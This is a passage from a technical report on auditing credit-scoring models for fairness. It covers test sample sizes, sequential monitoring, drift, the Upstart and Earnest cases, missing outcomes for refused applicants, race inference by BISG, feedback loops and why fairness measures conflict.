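Relman Colfax investigated a gap only if it was both statistically significant and large in practice. US courts disagree about whether someone who sues a lender must show that the gap is large in practice as well as statistically significant.

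### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for A and 54% for B, which is a ratio of 0.90. The lender wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, using a test that would give a false alarm only 5% of the time if the rates were equal. The number of applicants it needs from each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.60\times0.40+0.54\times0.46\big]}{(0.60-0.54)^2}\approx 1{,}064$$

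The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a small gap takes far more data. To detect a gap between approval rates of 60% and 48%, a ratio of 0.8, the lender would need only 267 people per group.

The example lender receives 2,000 applications a month from B, so it can run the larger test every month. A lender that received 100 would have to wait almost eleven months. If it tested after one month and found that it had approved 45 of the 100, the margin of error would be

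$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{100}}\approx 0.10$$

or about ten percentage points either way. The true rate for B could be anywhere from 35% to 55%. With A at 60%, the ratio could be as low as 0.59, a serious failure, or as high as 0.91, which would pass even at the stricter limit.

Some groups are too small to test for bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a way to calculate how many refusals in a small group would count as evidence of bias, and shows that in very small groups even refusing everyone would not be enough. For example, a lender that refuses 40% of all applicants would refuse three people in a row 6.4% of the time by chance alone, so three refusals in a group of three would not be significant at the 5% level. This makes it hard to check for bias against people with a combination of characteristics, such as older women from one ethnic minority.

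A verdict based on a result close to a limit can also change with numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models with different settings. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the margin of error included the limit, and in none of the 43 where it didn't. A lender should therefore report the margin along with the verdict, and treat a pass as undecided if the margin includes the limit.

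### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if the lender runs it once. If it runs an independent test every month for a year on a fair model, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%$$

If it compares four groups each month, the chance is about 92%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any such test will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it forever, even when the model is stable. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models, researchers repeated a standard test after every new observation and got false alarms in 75% of the unchanging data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may well start to ignore real ones.

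The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. The lender could keep the false-alarm rate for the whole year at 5% by dividing the 5% among its twelve tests. But it would then need about 1,860 people per group each month, instead of 1,064, to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same six-point gap. It would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

Sequential tests avoid that problem, because they allow the lender to look at the results as often as it likes. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in the form of a game. An auditor starts with £1 of imaginary money and bets that the model favours A. In each round she takes one new application from each group and updates her money:

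$$K_t=K_{t-1}\big[1+\lambda_t\,(D^A_t-D^B_t)\big]$$

$K_t$ is her money after round $t$, $D$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of her money she stakes. With a stake of 0.25, she gains 25% if the model approves only A's applicant and loses 25% if it approves only B's. If both applicants get the same decision, her money stays the same.

If the model approves both groups at the same rate, she is as likely to win as to lose, so on average her money doesn't grow. Her chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 5%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. She can therefore check after every round and raise the alarm as soon as she has £20. At the example lender's approval rates of 60% and 45%, her money would typically grow by about 2% a round and reach £20 after roughly 140 rounds. In the full method, she uses earlier results to adjust the stake and can also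 bet that the model favours B.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with conventional tests repeated on successive batches of data. They used models that violated equal opportunity and datasets including credit default records. The betting test stayed within its specified false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest at any given rate. The uncorrected conventional test was occasionally faster, but only at settings where it gave false alarms on fair models more than half the time, and correcting it made it slower.

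Few lenders need the groups' approval rates to be exactly equal, so Chugg and colleagues also give a version of their test that raises an alarm only if the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. However, this version takes a very long time to detect gaps just above the tolerance. If the true gap is six percentage points and the tolerance is five, their bound on the expected wait is more than 36 times what it would be with no tolerance.

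*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) uses the same kind of betting to audit several streams of data at once, which would suit a lender with several products. A lender may also want a running estimate of the gap instead of an alarm. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built programs that update such an estimate, with a margin of error, after every decision. Some of these margins hold at all times simultaneously, so a manager can check the estimate whenever she likes, but others are reliable only for a check at one time chosen in advance.

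### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the applicants, or in how their features relate to repayment. It can affect groups differently even if the lender doesn't change its model. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports gaps between racial groups in a credit-scoring model over several years. The gap in approval rates varied between about 1 and 3 percentage points, and the equal opportunity gap between about 1 and 8. The gaps changed most in 2020 and 2021, a period for which the researchers had simulated recession conditions, so this is weak evidence about real lending.

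A lender can also cause drift itself, as *FairSense* (2025) explains. Suppose group B's credit scores are lower on average and the lender approves the same share of both groups. It will then lend to people in B with weaker scores, who are more likely to default, and each default lowers the borrower's score further. A model that had equal approval rates at launch can end up with a widening gap between the groups.

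Slow changes like this are easy to miss if the lender judges each month separately. Narla uses a cumulative sum, which adds up how far the gap in approval rates exceeds 11 percentage points at each check and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. The example lender's gap is 15 points, so it would add 4 points a month and set off the alarm in the third month. A steady gap of 12 points would set it off in the eleventh month. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool, instead recalculates bias measures on a schedule and sends an alert when a result's margin of error falls outside the permitted range.

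There is little evidence on how well these methods detect real drift. Narla simulated the shift, and Chugg and colleagues created theirs by replacing a fair model with an unfair one partway through. Chugg and colleagues' test also isn't guaranteed to detect a temporary gap. Farran's monitor, which checks whether a model's predicted probabilities remain accurate, was much slower to detect a change when it affected only part of the data. This is a concern for fairness because a change may affect only a minority group.

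### What US bank supervisors mean by monitoring

The Federal Reserve issued its guidance, known as SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. It did so jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies describe two kinds of check that resemble output assessment:

- Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened, for example predicted defaults with actual ones.
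- Ongoing monitoring examines whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change.

If either check finds a problem, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

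The agencies don't treat these checks as a substitute for work on the data. They say a developer's tests may include assessing the data's quality and relevance, and they expect validators to review how the developers chose the data. A bank that buys a model should also find out what data the seller used to build it.

However, SR 26-2 is about risk to the bank. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which is different from unfairness to applicants. If the people the example lender approves repaid exactly as often as its model predicted, outcomes analysis would find nothing wrong, even though the approval ratio is 0.75. When the lender refuses a good applicant from B, it loses £100 of profit, but that loss never appears in its accounts and there is no default to investigate. A bank could follow the guidance closely without ever comparing approval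 rates by group.

The change also removed some older advice that did concern discrimination. The OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), its notice accompanying the guidance. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) had cited that bulletin for the point that a scoring system may be unlawful if the lender could replace one of its variables with another that predicts about as well and discriminates less.

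### Upstart: three years of outside testing

Upstart uses machine learning to assess applicants for consumer loans from its partner banks. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders such as Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but in December it agreed to let the firm Relman Colfax test its model. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation and a party to the agreement, published the text. The agreement made Relman Colfax a neutral monitor for two years from its first report, which came out in April 2021.

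The monitor compared approval rates and interest rates between groups, and checked whether any variable was a close proxy for a protected characteristic. Upstart didn't know its applicants' race, so the monitor relied on estimates from surnames and addresses. Someone with an equal estimated chance of being Black or White counted as half a person in each group. The estimates were too unreliable for Native American and multiracial applicants, so the monitor didn't test for disparities affecting them.

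In data from early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022, the approval ratio for Black applicants was below the limit of 0.90. The public reports leave out the exact figures. No other group the monitor tested was below the limit. The monitor also found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but judged the differences too small to investigate further. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) overstates this result by saying that the monitor found no disparities in pricing.

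The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, though it couldn't rule out that combinations of variables inside the model acted as one. This suggests that a lender can pass a careful check for proxies and still have a substantial gap in approvals. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge" and blamed decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores. If that is right, the gap comes at least partly from unfairness that the data record accurately.

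Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges serving mainly one minority counted, on average, the same as others. The monitor did not test whether this helped. During the monitorship, Upstart improved the tests it runs before each model update, adopted 0.90 as the threshold below which it looks for a fairer model, and restricted some variables that could reveal an applicant's age.

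Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should give up for a fairer model. The monitor had identified an alternative that would have narrowed the gap for Black applicants, but it was out of date because Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax warned that if a lender accepts only alternatives that perform exactly as well as its current model, it will rarely adopt one, and its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The public record shows that three years of monitoring improved Upstart's procedures, but it does not show that the gap narrowed as a result.

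### Earnest: a lender that did not test

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that the student lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations. Earnest denies them, and no court has ruled on them.

The Attorney General's main allegation about monitoring is that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White ones to be refused or offered worse terms, but the settlement includes no figures. Testing the model's results by group before release might have caught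 the problem. Earnest's policy required someone to certify each new lending criterion as fair, but according to the Attorney General, its compliance officer never received a certificate.

Some of the alleged faults began with loan staff. Until 2018, they could overrule the model without a written policy on when to do so, and some discussed their own biases in internal messages. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to copy earlier lending decisions that were arbitrary and unfair. If so, the staff's judgements had become training data, and monitoring only the older model's scores would have missed them.

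Earnest must now test its lending models every year, and also after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It has to set up an oversight team and let staff raise concerns about bias without reprisals. For each application it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and any later repayment history. It must also send the Attorney General a report on a full review of its compliance, then annual reports for three years.

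The settlement also restricts the model's inputs. Earnest may not use a college's default rate or ranking in any current or future model, regardless of the test results for the model's decisions. But the settlement sets no minimum approval ratio, so Earnest still has to decide how large a gap in approval rates requires action.

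## What output assessment cannot show

Earnest must now keep the repayment history for each application, but only applicants who received a loan have one. These missing results are the most serious of several problems with relying only on a model's outputs. Some of the problems have good remedies, and others would affect a lender just as much if it worked on its data instead.

### Refused applicants have no results

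When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody knows whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and it can affect most of the people a model scores. *Hidden Tails* (2026), for example, uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender that rejected 86% of them.

In one month, the example lender approved 4,800 of A's 8,000 applicants and 900 of B's 2,000. Suppose that a year later, 5% of the approved borrowers in each group have defaulted. These equal default rates don't show whether the lender was equally good at finding each group's reliable borrowers, because that also depends on how many of the 4,300 people it refused would have repaid.

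| | Group A | Group B, if 285 refused applicants would have repaid | Group B, if 570 would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 4,560 | 855 | 855 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 1,520 | 285 | 570 |
| Share of good applicants approved | 75% | 75% | 60% |

If the lender refused 285 creditworthy applicants in group B, it meets equal opportunity, because it wrongly refused 25% of creditworthy applicants in each group. If it refused 570, it wrongly refused 40% of those in B and only 25% of those in A. The lender's records would be the same in both cases, because they don't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

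*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that finding no gap among approved people doesn't show that there is none among all applicants. If a lender calculates equal opportunity from approved people alone, the gap is always zero, because the lender approved every good borrower in those records. The approval ratio avoids this problem. The example lender's ratio of 0.75 would prompt an investigation in both cases, without showing which case was real.

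In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform by comparing the lender's returns on loans to different groups. A lender would pass this test even if it refused some minority applicants at random, as long as it offered fair terms to the rest. The researchers therefore drew conclusions about the platform's prices but not its approvals.

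### What it costs to find out

The most reliable remedy is again to approve some applicants at random. Kozodoi and colleagues report that when Monedo approved 1,967 applicants at random, 66% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of those it had approved normally. A lender may not need many such loans. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) report experiments on three real datasets in which approving 2–5% of refused applicants was enough to diagnose how serious the problem was, at almost no cost.

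The cost depends heavily on how much the lender loses on each default, though. If the example lender approved a random 5% of the month's refusals, it would make 160 loans to A and 55 to B. The 55 loans would show the repayment rate among B's refused applicants to within about 13 percentage points, enough to distinguish 285 good applicants in 1,100 from 570. But if there were 570, the lender would lose about £89,000 on the experiment, nearly a third of the profit on its ordinary loans that month, and about 110 people would default on loans they would not otherwise have received. The lender could run the experiment once a year, or limit it to people just below the threshold, but the second option would teach it nothing about people further down. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) argues that limited exploration of this kind can eventually increase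 a lender's profit because it leads to better decisions.

Guessing the missing results, which lenders call reject inference, is cheaper. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in those guesses affect a comparison between groups. For the gap in the share of applicants who would repay,

$$\text{estimated gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_B\,\epsilon_B-r_A\,\epsilon_A)$$

where $r$ is a group's refusal rate and $\epsilon$ is the average error of the guesses about its refused members. The example lender refuses 55% of B and 40% of A. If its guesses are 10 percentage points too low for both groups, they make B look 5.5 points worse and A only 4 points worse. Guesses that are equally wrong for everyone still distort the gap by 1.5 points.

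Credit-scoring specialists disagree about whether reject inference works. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, some attribute any benefit to chance, while others see moderate gains. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted ones ended in default. An earlier analysis had corrected for the missing results. The new paper, which shares an author with that analysis, concludes that the data can't determine what the correction was meant to correct.

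Kozodoi and colleagues had more success using guesses to test a model than to train one. Their method uses each refused applicant's existing score to draw a provisional result, measures the model on everyone, and repeats this many times. When they checked it against the random loans, the typical error in estimating how often the model would rank a repayer above a defaulter fell from 12 percentage points to 1. This is encouraging, but it concerns accuracy across all applicants. If the existing scores underrate B's refused applicants more than A's, the method would carry that error into a comparison of the groups.

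Another option is to check whether refused applicants repaid other lenders, as Blattner and Nelson did with mortgage applicants' other debts. This leaves out people whom every lender refused, and it assumes that someone who repays a car loan, for example, would also have repaid the loan they were refused. A rougher method is to label refused applicants by their credit-bureau scores, but in Kozodoi and colleagues' tests this did slightly worse than ignoring those applicants.

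A lender can also calculate the range of possible results. In the example, if none of B's refused applicants would have repaid, the lender approved all of B's applicants who would have. If all of the refused applicants would have repaid, it approved only 44% of those who would have. For A, the range is 59% to 100%. The true gap could therefore be as large as 56 points against B or 41 points against A, which is too wide a range to be of much use. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies the same idea to a narrower question, whether another model could be both more accurate and fairer, with fairness defined as equal approval rates. The test checks every possible set of missing results. If the current model could be improved in both respects under all of them, the lender knows that a better model is possible, even though it doesn't know whether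 anyone it refused would have repaid.

### Judging a model by the records it learned from

Even complete repayment results can mislead, because a test that uses them treats them as the truth. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending at American financial institutions, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. One participant's institution compares the default rate a model predicts for each group with that group's past rate. It considers the model low risk if the model doesn't widen the historical gap between groups.

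The example lender's past default rates were 10% for A and 20% for B, so a model that predicted those rates would pass an output assessment based on them. But suppose a quarter of B's 400 defaults happened because the lender had overcharged those borrowers. At fair prices, B's default rate would have been 15%. The model would pass because it predicted the higher rate that the overcharging caused.

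Some checks on a model's outputs are close to circular. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, researchers used the existing model to score applicants whom the lender had rejected. None scored as low risk, and the researchers took this as evidence that the rejections reflected real credit risk. But a model trained on a lender's past approvals could easily give poor scores to the applicants that the lender refused, whether or not those refusals were right.

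An assessor could instead use a measure that doesn't depend on repayment, such as the approval ratio, but Coots and colleagues point out that a low ratio may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. They prefer to compare profits. If a lender prices risk accurately, its loans to each group should earn similar returns, and a group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much. On the platform they studied, loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3–8.8% for the other racial groups. They attribute these differences at least partly to a risk model that overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

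Comparing profits could reveal overcharging that seems justified when only default rates are compared. But if high interest pushes some borrowers into default, the lender's losses on them offset the extra interest that the others pay, so the returns may look equal despite the overcharging.

### Inferring who belongs to which group

Lenders can't compare groups without knowing who is in them. Where US lenders can't collect applicants' race, they usually estimate it from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Black and colleagues found that a CFPB paper on the method had given many companies tacit permission to use it. The formula is

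$$\text{chance of belonging to group }r=\frac{a_r\,b_r}{\sum_k a_k\,b_k}$$

Here $a_r$ is the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to racial group $r$, and $b_r$ is the share of that group's total population who live in the applicant's area. The sum covers every racial group. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and an area is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The chance that a resident with that surname is Black is then (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 73%.

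The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname has nothing to do with where they live. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) lists reasons this assumption fails. For example, relatives often live near each other, and Indian and Chinese families, whom the method counts as one group, have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

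In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race to test a version of the race-inference method that also uses first names. This version classed 32% of Black voters as White, and only 20% of the people it classed as "Others" belonged in that category. The researchers then matched the voters with typical car insurance prices for their area, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were \$2.66 a month higher than White voters' by self-reported race and \$3.42 higher by inferred race. For Hispanic voters, the difference was \$3.55 by self-reported race and \$3.32 by inferred race.

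When the method misclassifies White people as Black, the two averages move closer together. This error alone would have cut the \$2.66 gap to \$1.71. But the method also tends to assign people to the largest group in their area, which can widen the gap because prices also differ between areas.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how inferring applicants' race from their neighbourhood can badly distort an audit. A high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged race and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged race and 30% for the disadvantaged one, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's larger race would find rates of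 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

Upstart's monitor instead counted each applicant partly in each group. In Chen and colleagues' example, this fractional counting gives the correct gap of 40 points, because approval depends only on the neighbourhood. But if a lender favours one race among people who live in the same place, which an auditor would especially want to detect, fractional counting credits some of the favoured race's approvals to the other race and understates the gap. On about 17 million US mortgage applications, with race inferred from location alone, Chen and colleagues found that assigning each person to one race overstated the gaps between groups, while fractional counting understated them. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a similar result for small-business loans, where fractional counting with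 BISG gave a gap of 1.4 percentage points and inferring race from images gave 2.3. If the same thing happened at Upstart, its real approval gap was wider than the monitor's estimate.

A better formula can't fully solve this. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that an auditor generally can't determine the exact size of a gap from data of this kind. If a neighbourhood has 70 applicants from A and 30 from B, and the lender approves 50 of them, those 50 could include all 30 applicants from B or none of them. Kallus and colleagues suggest reporting the full range of gaps that fit the data. If the smallest is above zero, the auditor has found a real disparity. If the range runs from a large gap in one direction to a large gap in the other, the audit is inconclusive.

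The better remedy is to ask people directly about characteristics such as race. Chen and colleagues note that US lenders may ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, for compliance checks only, and the EU's AI Act lets firms process some sensitive data to detect bias. But people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

### Harm comes before the evidence

Suppose the example lender releases a model that predicts a 5% default rate among the people in B whom it approves, when the true rate is 8%. It lends to 900 of them a month and counts defaults over twelve months. By the time it has full results for the first month's loans, it will have lent to about 10,800 members of B, and about 324 more of them will default than it expected. Longer loans take longer to assess, and the audit that Coots and colleagues published in December 2025 covered three-year loans made in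 2019.

A lender can watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first three months. This would probably catch a large error much sooner. But it relies on early missed payments predicting later default equally well in both groups, which may not be true if B's members more often have irregular pay and catch up later. The lender can also compare approval rates and prices on the day it decides. That would reveal a sudden drop in approvals for B, but not that the lender was making loans to people who couldn't afford them.

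### Groups that nobody compares

Averages can hide a problem that affects people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose a lender approves 70% of younger women and older men, but only 50% of older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 60% for women, men, older people and younger people, so separate tests for sex and age would show no difference.

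The lender can test the combinations, but each has fewer people in it. If older women made up a tenth of B's 2,000 monthly applicants, the example lender would need more than five months of applications to detect an approval ratio of 0.90 reliably. Pooling data across months helps if the model stays the same. Coots and colleagues had enough loans to compare men and women within each racial group, and found that loans to men consistently earned less. If a lender has to infer race, results for combinations that include it are even less reliable.

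Some groups go untested because nobody requires it. Besides race and sex, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers characteristics such as religion, marital status and age. But an engineer told Black and colleagues that firms mostly tested for race and sex, and were "not very interested" in working out how to test for the others, because regulators seemed satisfied. Lenders could easily test for characteristics they already record, such as age.

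### People who never apply

A lender can even look fairer in monitoring by putting people off applying. Suppose 500 members of B, all of whom the example lender would have refused, hear that it turns people like them down and stop applying. The lender still approves 900 applicants from B, but out of 1,500 instead of 2,000. B's approval rate rises from 45% to 60%, the same as A's, and the approval ratio rises from 0.75 to 1.

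*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this kind of self-selection, in which one round of decisions changes who applies in the next. Its example is speech recognition software that works poorly for non-native speakers. They stop using it, so the developers receive recordings only from native speakers and may never notice the problem.

A lender can look for missing applicants by comparing the people who apply with the people who live in the areas it serves, or by checking who saw its advertisements. US mortgage lenders must publish data on individual loans, so outsiders can compare one lender with others in the same area. The lender may not have caused a shortfall in applications from B, since people also choose lenders for their branches or prices. But these checks would at least reveal a change like the one in the example, which looks like an improvement when measured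 by the approval ratio.

### How decisions shape the next dataset

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) distinguishes two ways a lending decision can influence later ones. The decision can determine which results the lender has for training its next model, and it can change the applicant's record.

A feedback loop can run through the training data. For example, a lender might have two kinds of applicant: people paid monthly, who mostly belong to A, and people paid weekly, who mostly belong to B. The true repayment rate is 92% for both. Each year the lender estimates the rate for each kind from all its past loans, and approves that kind if the estimate is at least 90%. It has made 400 loans to people paid monthly but only 50 to people paid weekly, and by bad luck 6 of those 50 defaulted.

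| Year | Paid monthly: repaid | Estimate | Decision | Paid weekly: repaid | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 366 of 400 | 91.5% | Approve | 44 of 50 | 88% | Refuse |
| 2 | 734 of 800 | 91.8% | Approve | 44 of 50 | 88% | Refuse |
| 3 | 1,102 of 1,200 | 91.8% | Approve | 44 of 50 | 88% | Refuse |
| 4 | 1,470 of 1,600 | 91.9% | Approve | 44 of 50 | 88% | Refuse |

Each year the lender learns more about people paid monthly but nothing about people paid weekly, so it never corrects its mistake. If it had overestimated a group instead, it would have lent to them, seen the defaults and adjusted. Small groups are more likely to be underestimated in this way. With 50 loans, the estimate would fall below 90% by chance about one time in five, compared with about one in sixteen for 400 loans.

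Monitoring would show that the lender approves far fewer people in B, but its validators would find that the refusals matched the repayment records. To break the loop, the lender has to act against its own estimate. If it lent to another 50 people paid weekly and 46 repaid, the total would be 90 repaid out of 100, and it would start approving them. At the example lender's profit and loss per loan, the experiment would also make £1,000.

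More rounds of retraining don't necessarily solve the problem. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model 500 times on the applicants it had approved. The model improved as the data grew, but the default rate among the applicants it would approve stayed about six percentage points higher, on average, than with a model trained on the repayment outcomes of all applicants.

The second kind of loop involves people's credit records. Repaying a loan improves a person's score. A refused applicant may apply elsewhere, and *FairSense* points out that the resulting credit checks can lower that person's score further. The scores of two initially equally reliable people on either side of a threshold can therefore diverge, and a later audit would find that the refused person does have the weaker record.

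### Would work on the data avoid these problems?

Much of the information that an auditor lacks is also missing from the training files, so the limits of output assessment are not a strong argument for having lenders clean their data first.

| Problem | What work on the data can do |
|---|---|
| No results for refused applicants | Nothing, unless the lender approves some of them or finds their results elsewhere |
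| Biased results | Correct errors that the lender can verify, such as wrongly recorded defaults |
| Unknown group membership | Nothing, unless the lender collects it |
| Late defaults | Catch some faults before release, though the newest usable loans are already a year old |
| Small and overlapping groups | Improve predictions by adding real records |
| People who never apply | Nothing, unless the lender seeks them out |
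| Feedback loops | Prevent some early errors, but not the loss of later results |

The clearest advantage of data work is that it can prevent harm that monitoring would detect only afterward. If a lender finds another person's default in someone's file before training, it can correct the error before it affects a decision. More records at the start would also have made the mistake about people paid weekly less likely.

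Reweighing and relabelling depend on the same group-membership column as an audit. If that column comes from BISG, which classes a third of group B's borrowers as members of group A, the lender will adjust the wrong people's records. It would probably then use the same column to check its decisions, so the audit could repeat the error instead of exposing it.

Approving some applicants at random and asking voluntary questions about race would help a lender both correct its training data and assess its model's outputs, and it would only need to collect the data once. If the lender has to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid, Kozodoi and colleagues' results suggest that the guesses are more useful for assessment than for training. On microloans averaging \$375, they estimated that better guesses would add about \$3 of profit per loan if the lender used them to train its model,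 and about \$29 if it used them to evaluate the model and choose how many applicants to approve. They measured profit, and nobody has shown that the same holds for fairness between groups.

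## Fairness trade-offs in credit, insurance and fraud detection

Suppose the example lender knew every applicant's group and whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could then calculate all four fairness measures exactly, but it still couldn't satisfy them all. Some conflict whenever groups repay at different rates and nobody can predict perfectly who will repay.

### Why the measures conflict

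The conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and with reoffending rates that far apart, equally reliable ratings have to produce unequal error rates.

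Her argument works for loans too. For any one group, let

- $p$ be the base rate, here the share of applicants who would repay;
- $TPR$, the true positive rate, be the share of repayers whom the lender approves;
- $FPR$, the false positive rate, be the share of defaulters whom it approves;
- $PPV$, the positive predictive value, be the share of approved people who repay.

Out of $N$ applicants, the lender approves $N\,p\,TPR$ repayers and $N(1-p)\,FPR$ defaulters. Dividing the approved defaulters by the approved repayers gives

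$$\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}=\frac{(1-p)\,FPR}{p\,TPR}$$

and rearranging gives

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times TPR$$

Equal opportunity requires the same $TPR$ in every group, and predictive parity requires the same $PPV$. If a lender meets both, each group's $FPR$ depends only on its base rate $p$. Groups with different base rates must then have different values of $FPR$, so the lender fails equalised odds.

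Suppose 90% of A's applicants and 80% of B's would repay. The lender approves 90% of the repayers in each group, and 95% of the people it approves in each group repay. Then

$$FPR_A=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times0.9\approx0.43\qquad FPR_B=\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times0.9\approx0.19$$

The lender approves 43% of A's defaulters but only 19% of B's. The reason is easier to see in a count of people.

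| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, approved | 810 | 720 |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, approved | 43 | 38 |

Similar numbers of defaulters get loans in both groups, but A has half as many defaulters, so a defaulter in A is about twice as likely to get a loan.

The lender cannot close this gap without creating another. If it raised the share of B's defaulters it approves to 43%, to match A, only 89% of B's approved borrowers would repay. If it instead lowered the share of A's defaulters it approves to 19% and kept repayment at 95%, it would have to approve 40% of A's repayers instead of 90%.

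Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group, so that 90% of the people in A who score 0.9 repay, and 90% of those in B. They also wanted repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters likewise. Call those two averages $x$ and $y$. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate, so

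$$0.9x+0.1y=0.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.8x+0.2y=0.8$$

The only solution is $x=1$ and $y=0$, so the lender would have to predict perfectly, giving every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0.

The two exceptions are therefore perfect prediction and equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can nearly meet all three conditions only in cases close to one of these exceptions. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including a loan officer's judgement.

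Neither exception helps a lender much. When base rates are equal, the simplest way to meet the conditions is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for choosing borrowers. A lender that predicted perfectly would approve 90% of A and 80% of B, giving an approval ratio of 0.89, just under the 0.90 limit that Upstart's monitor used.

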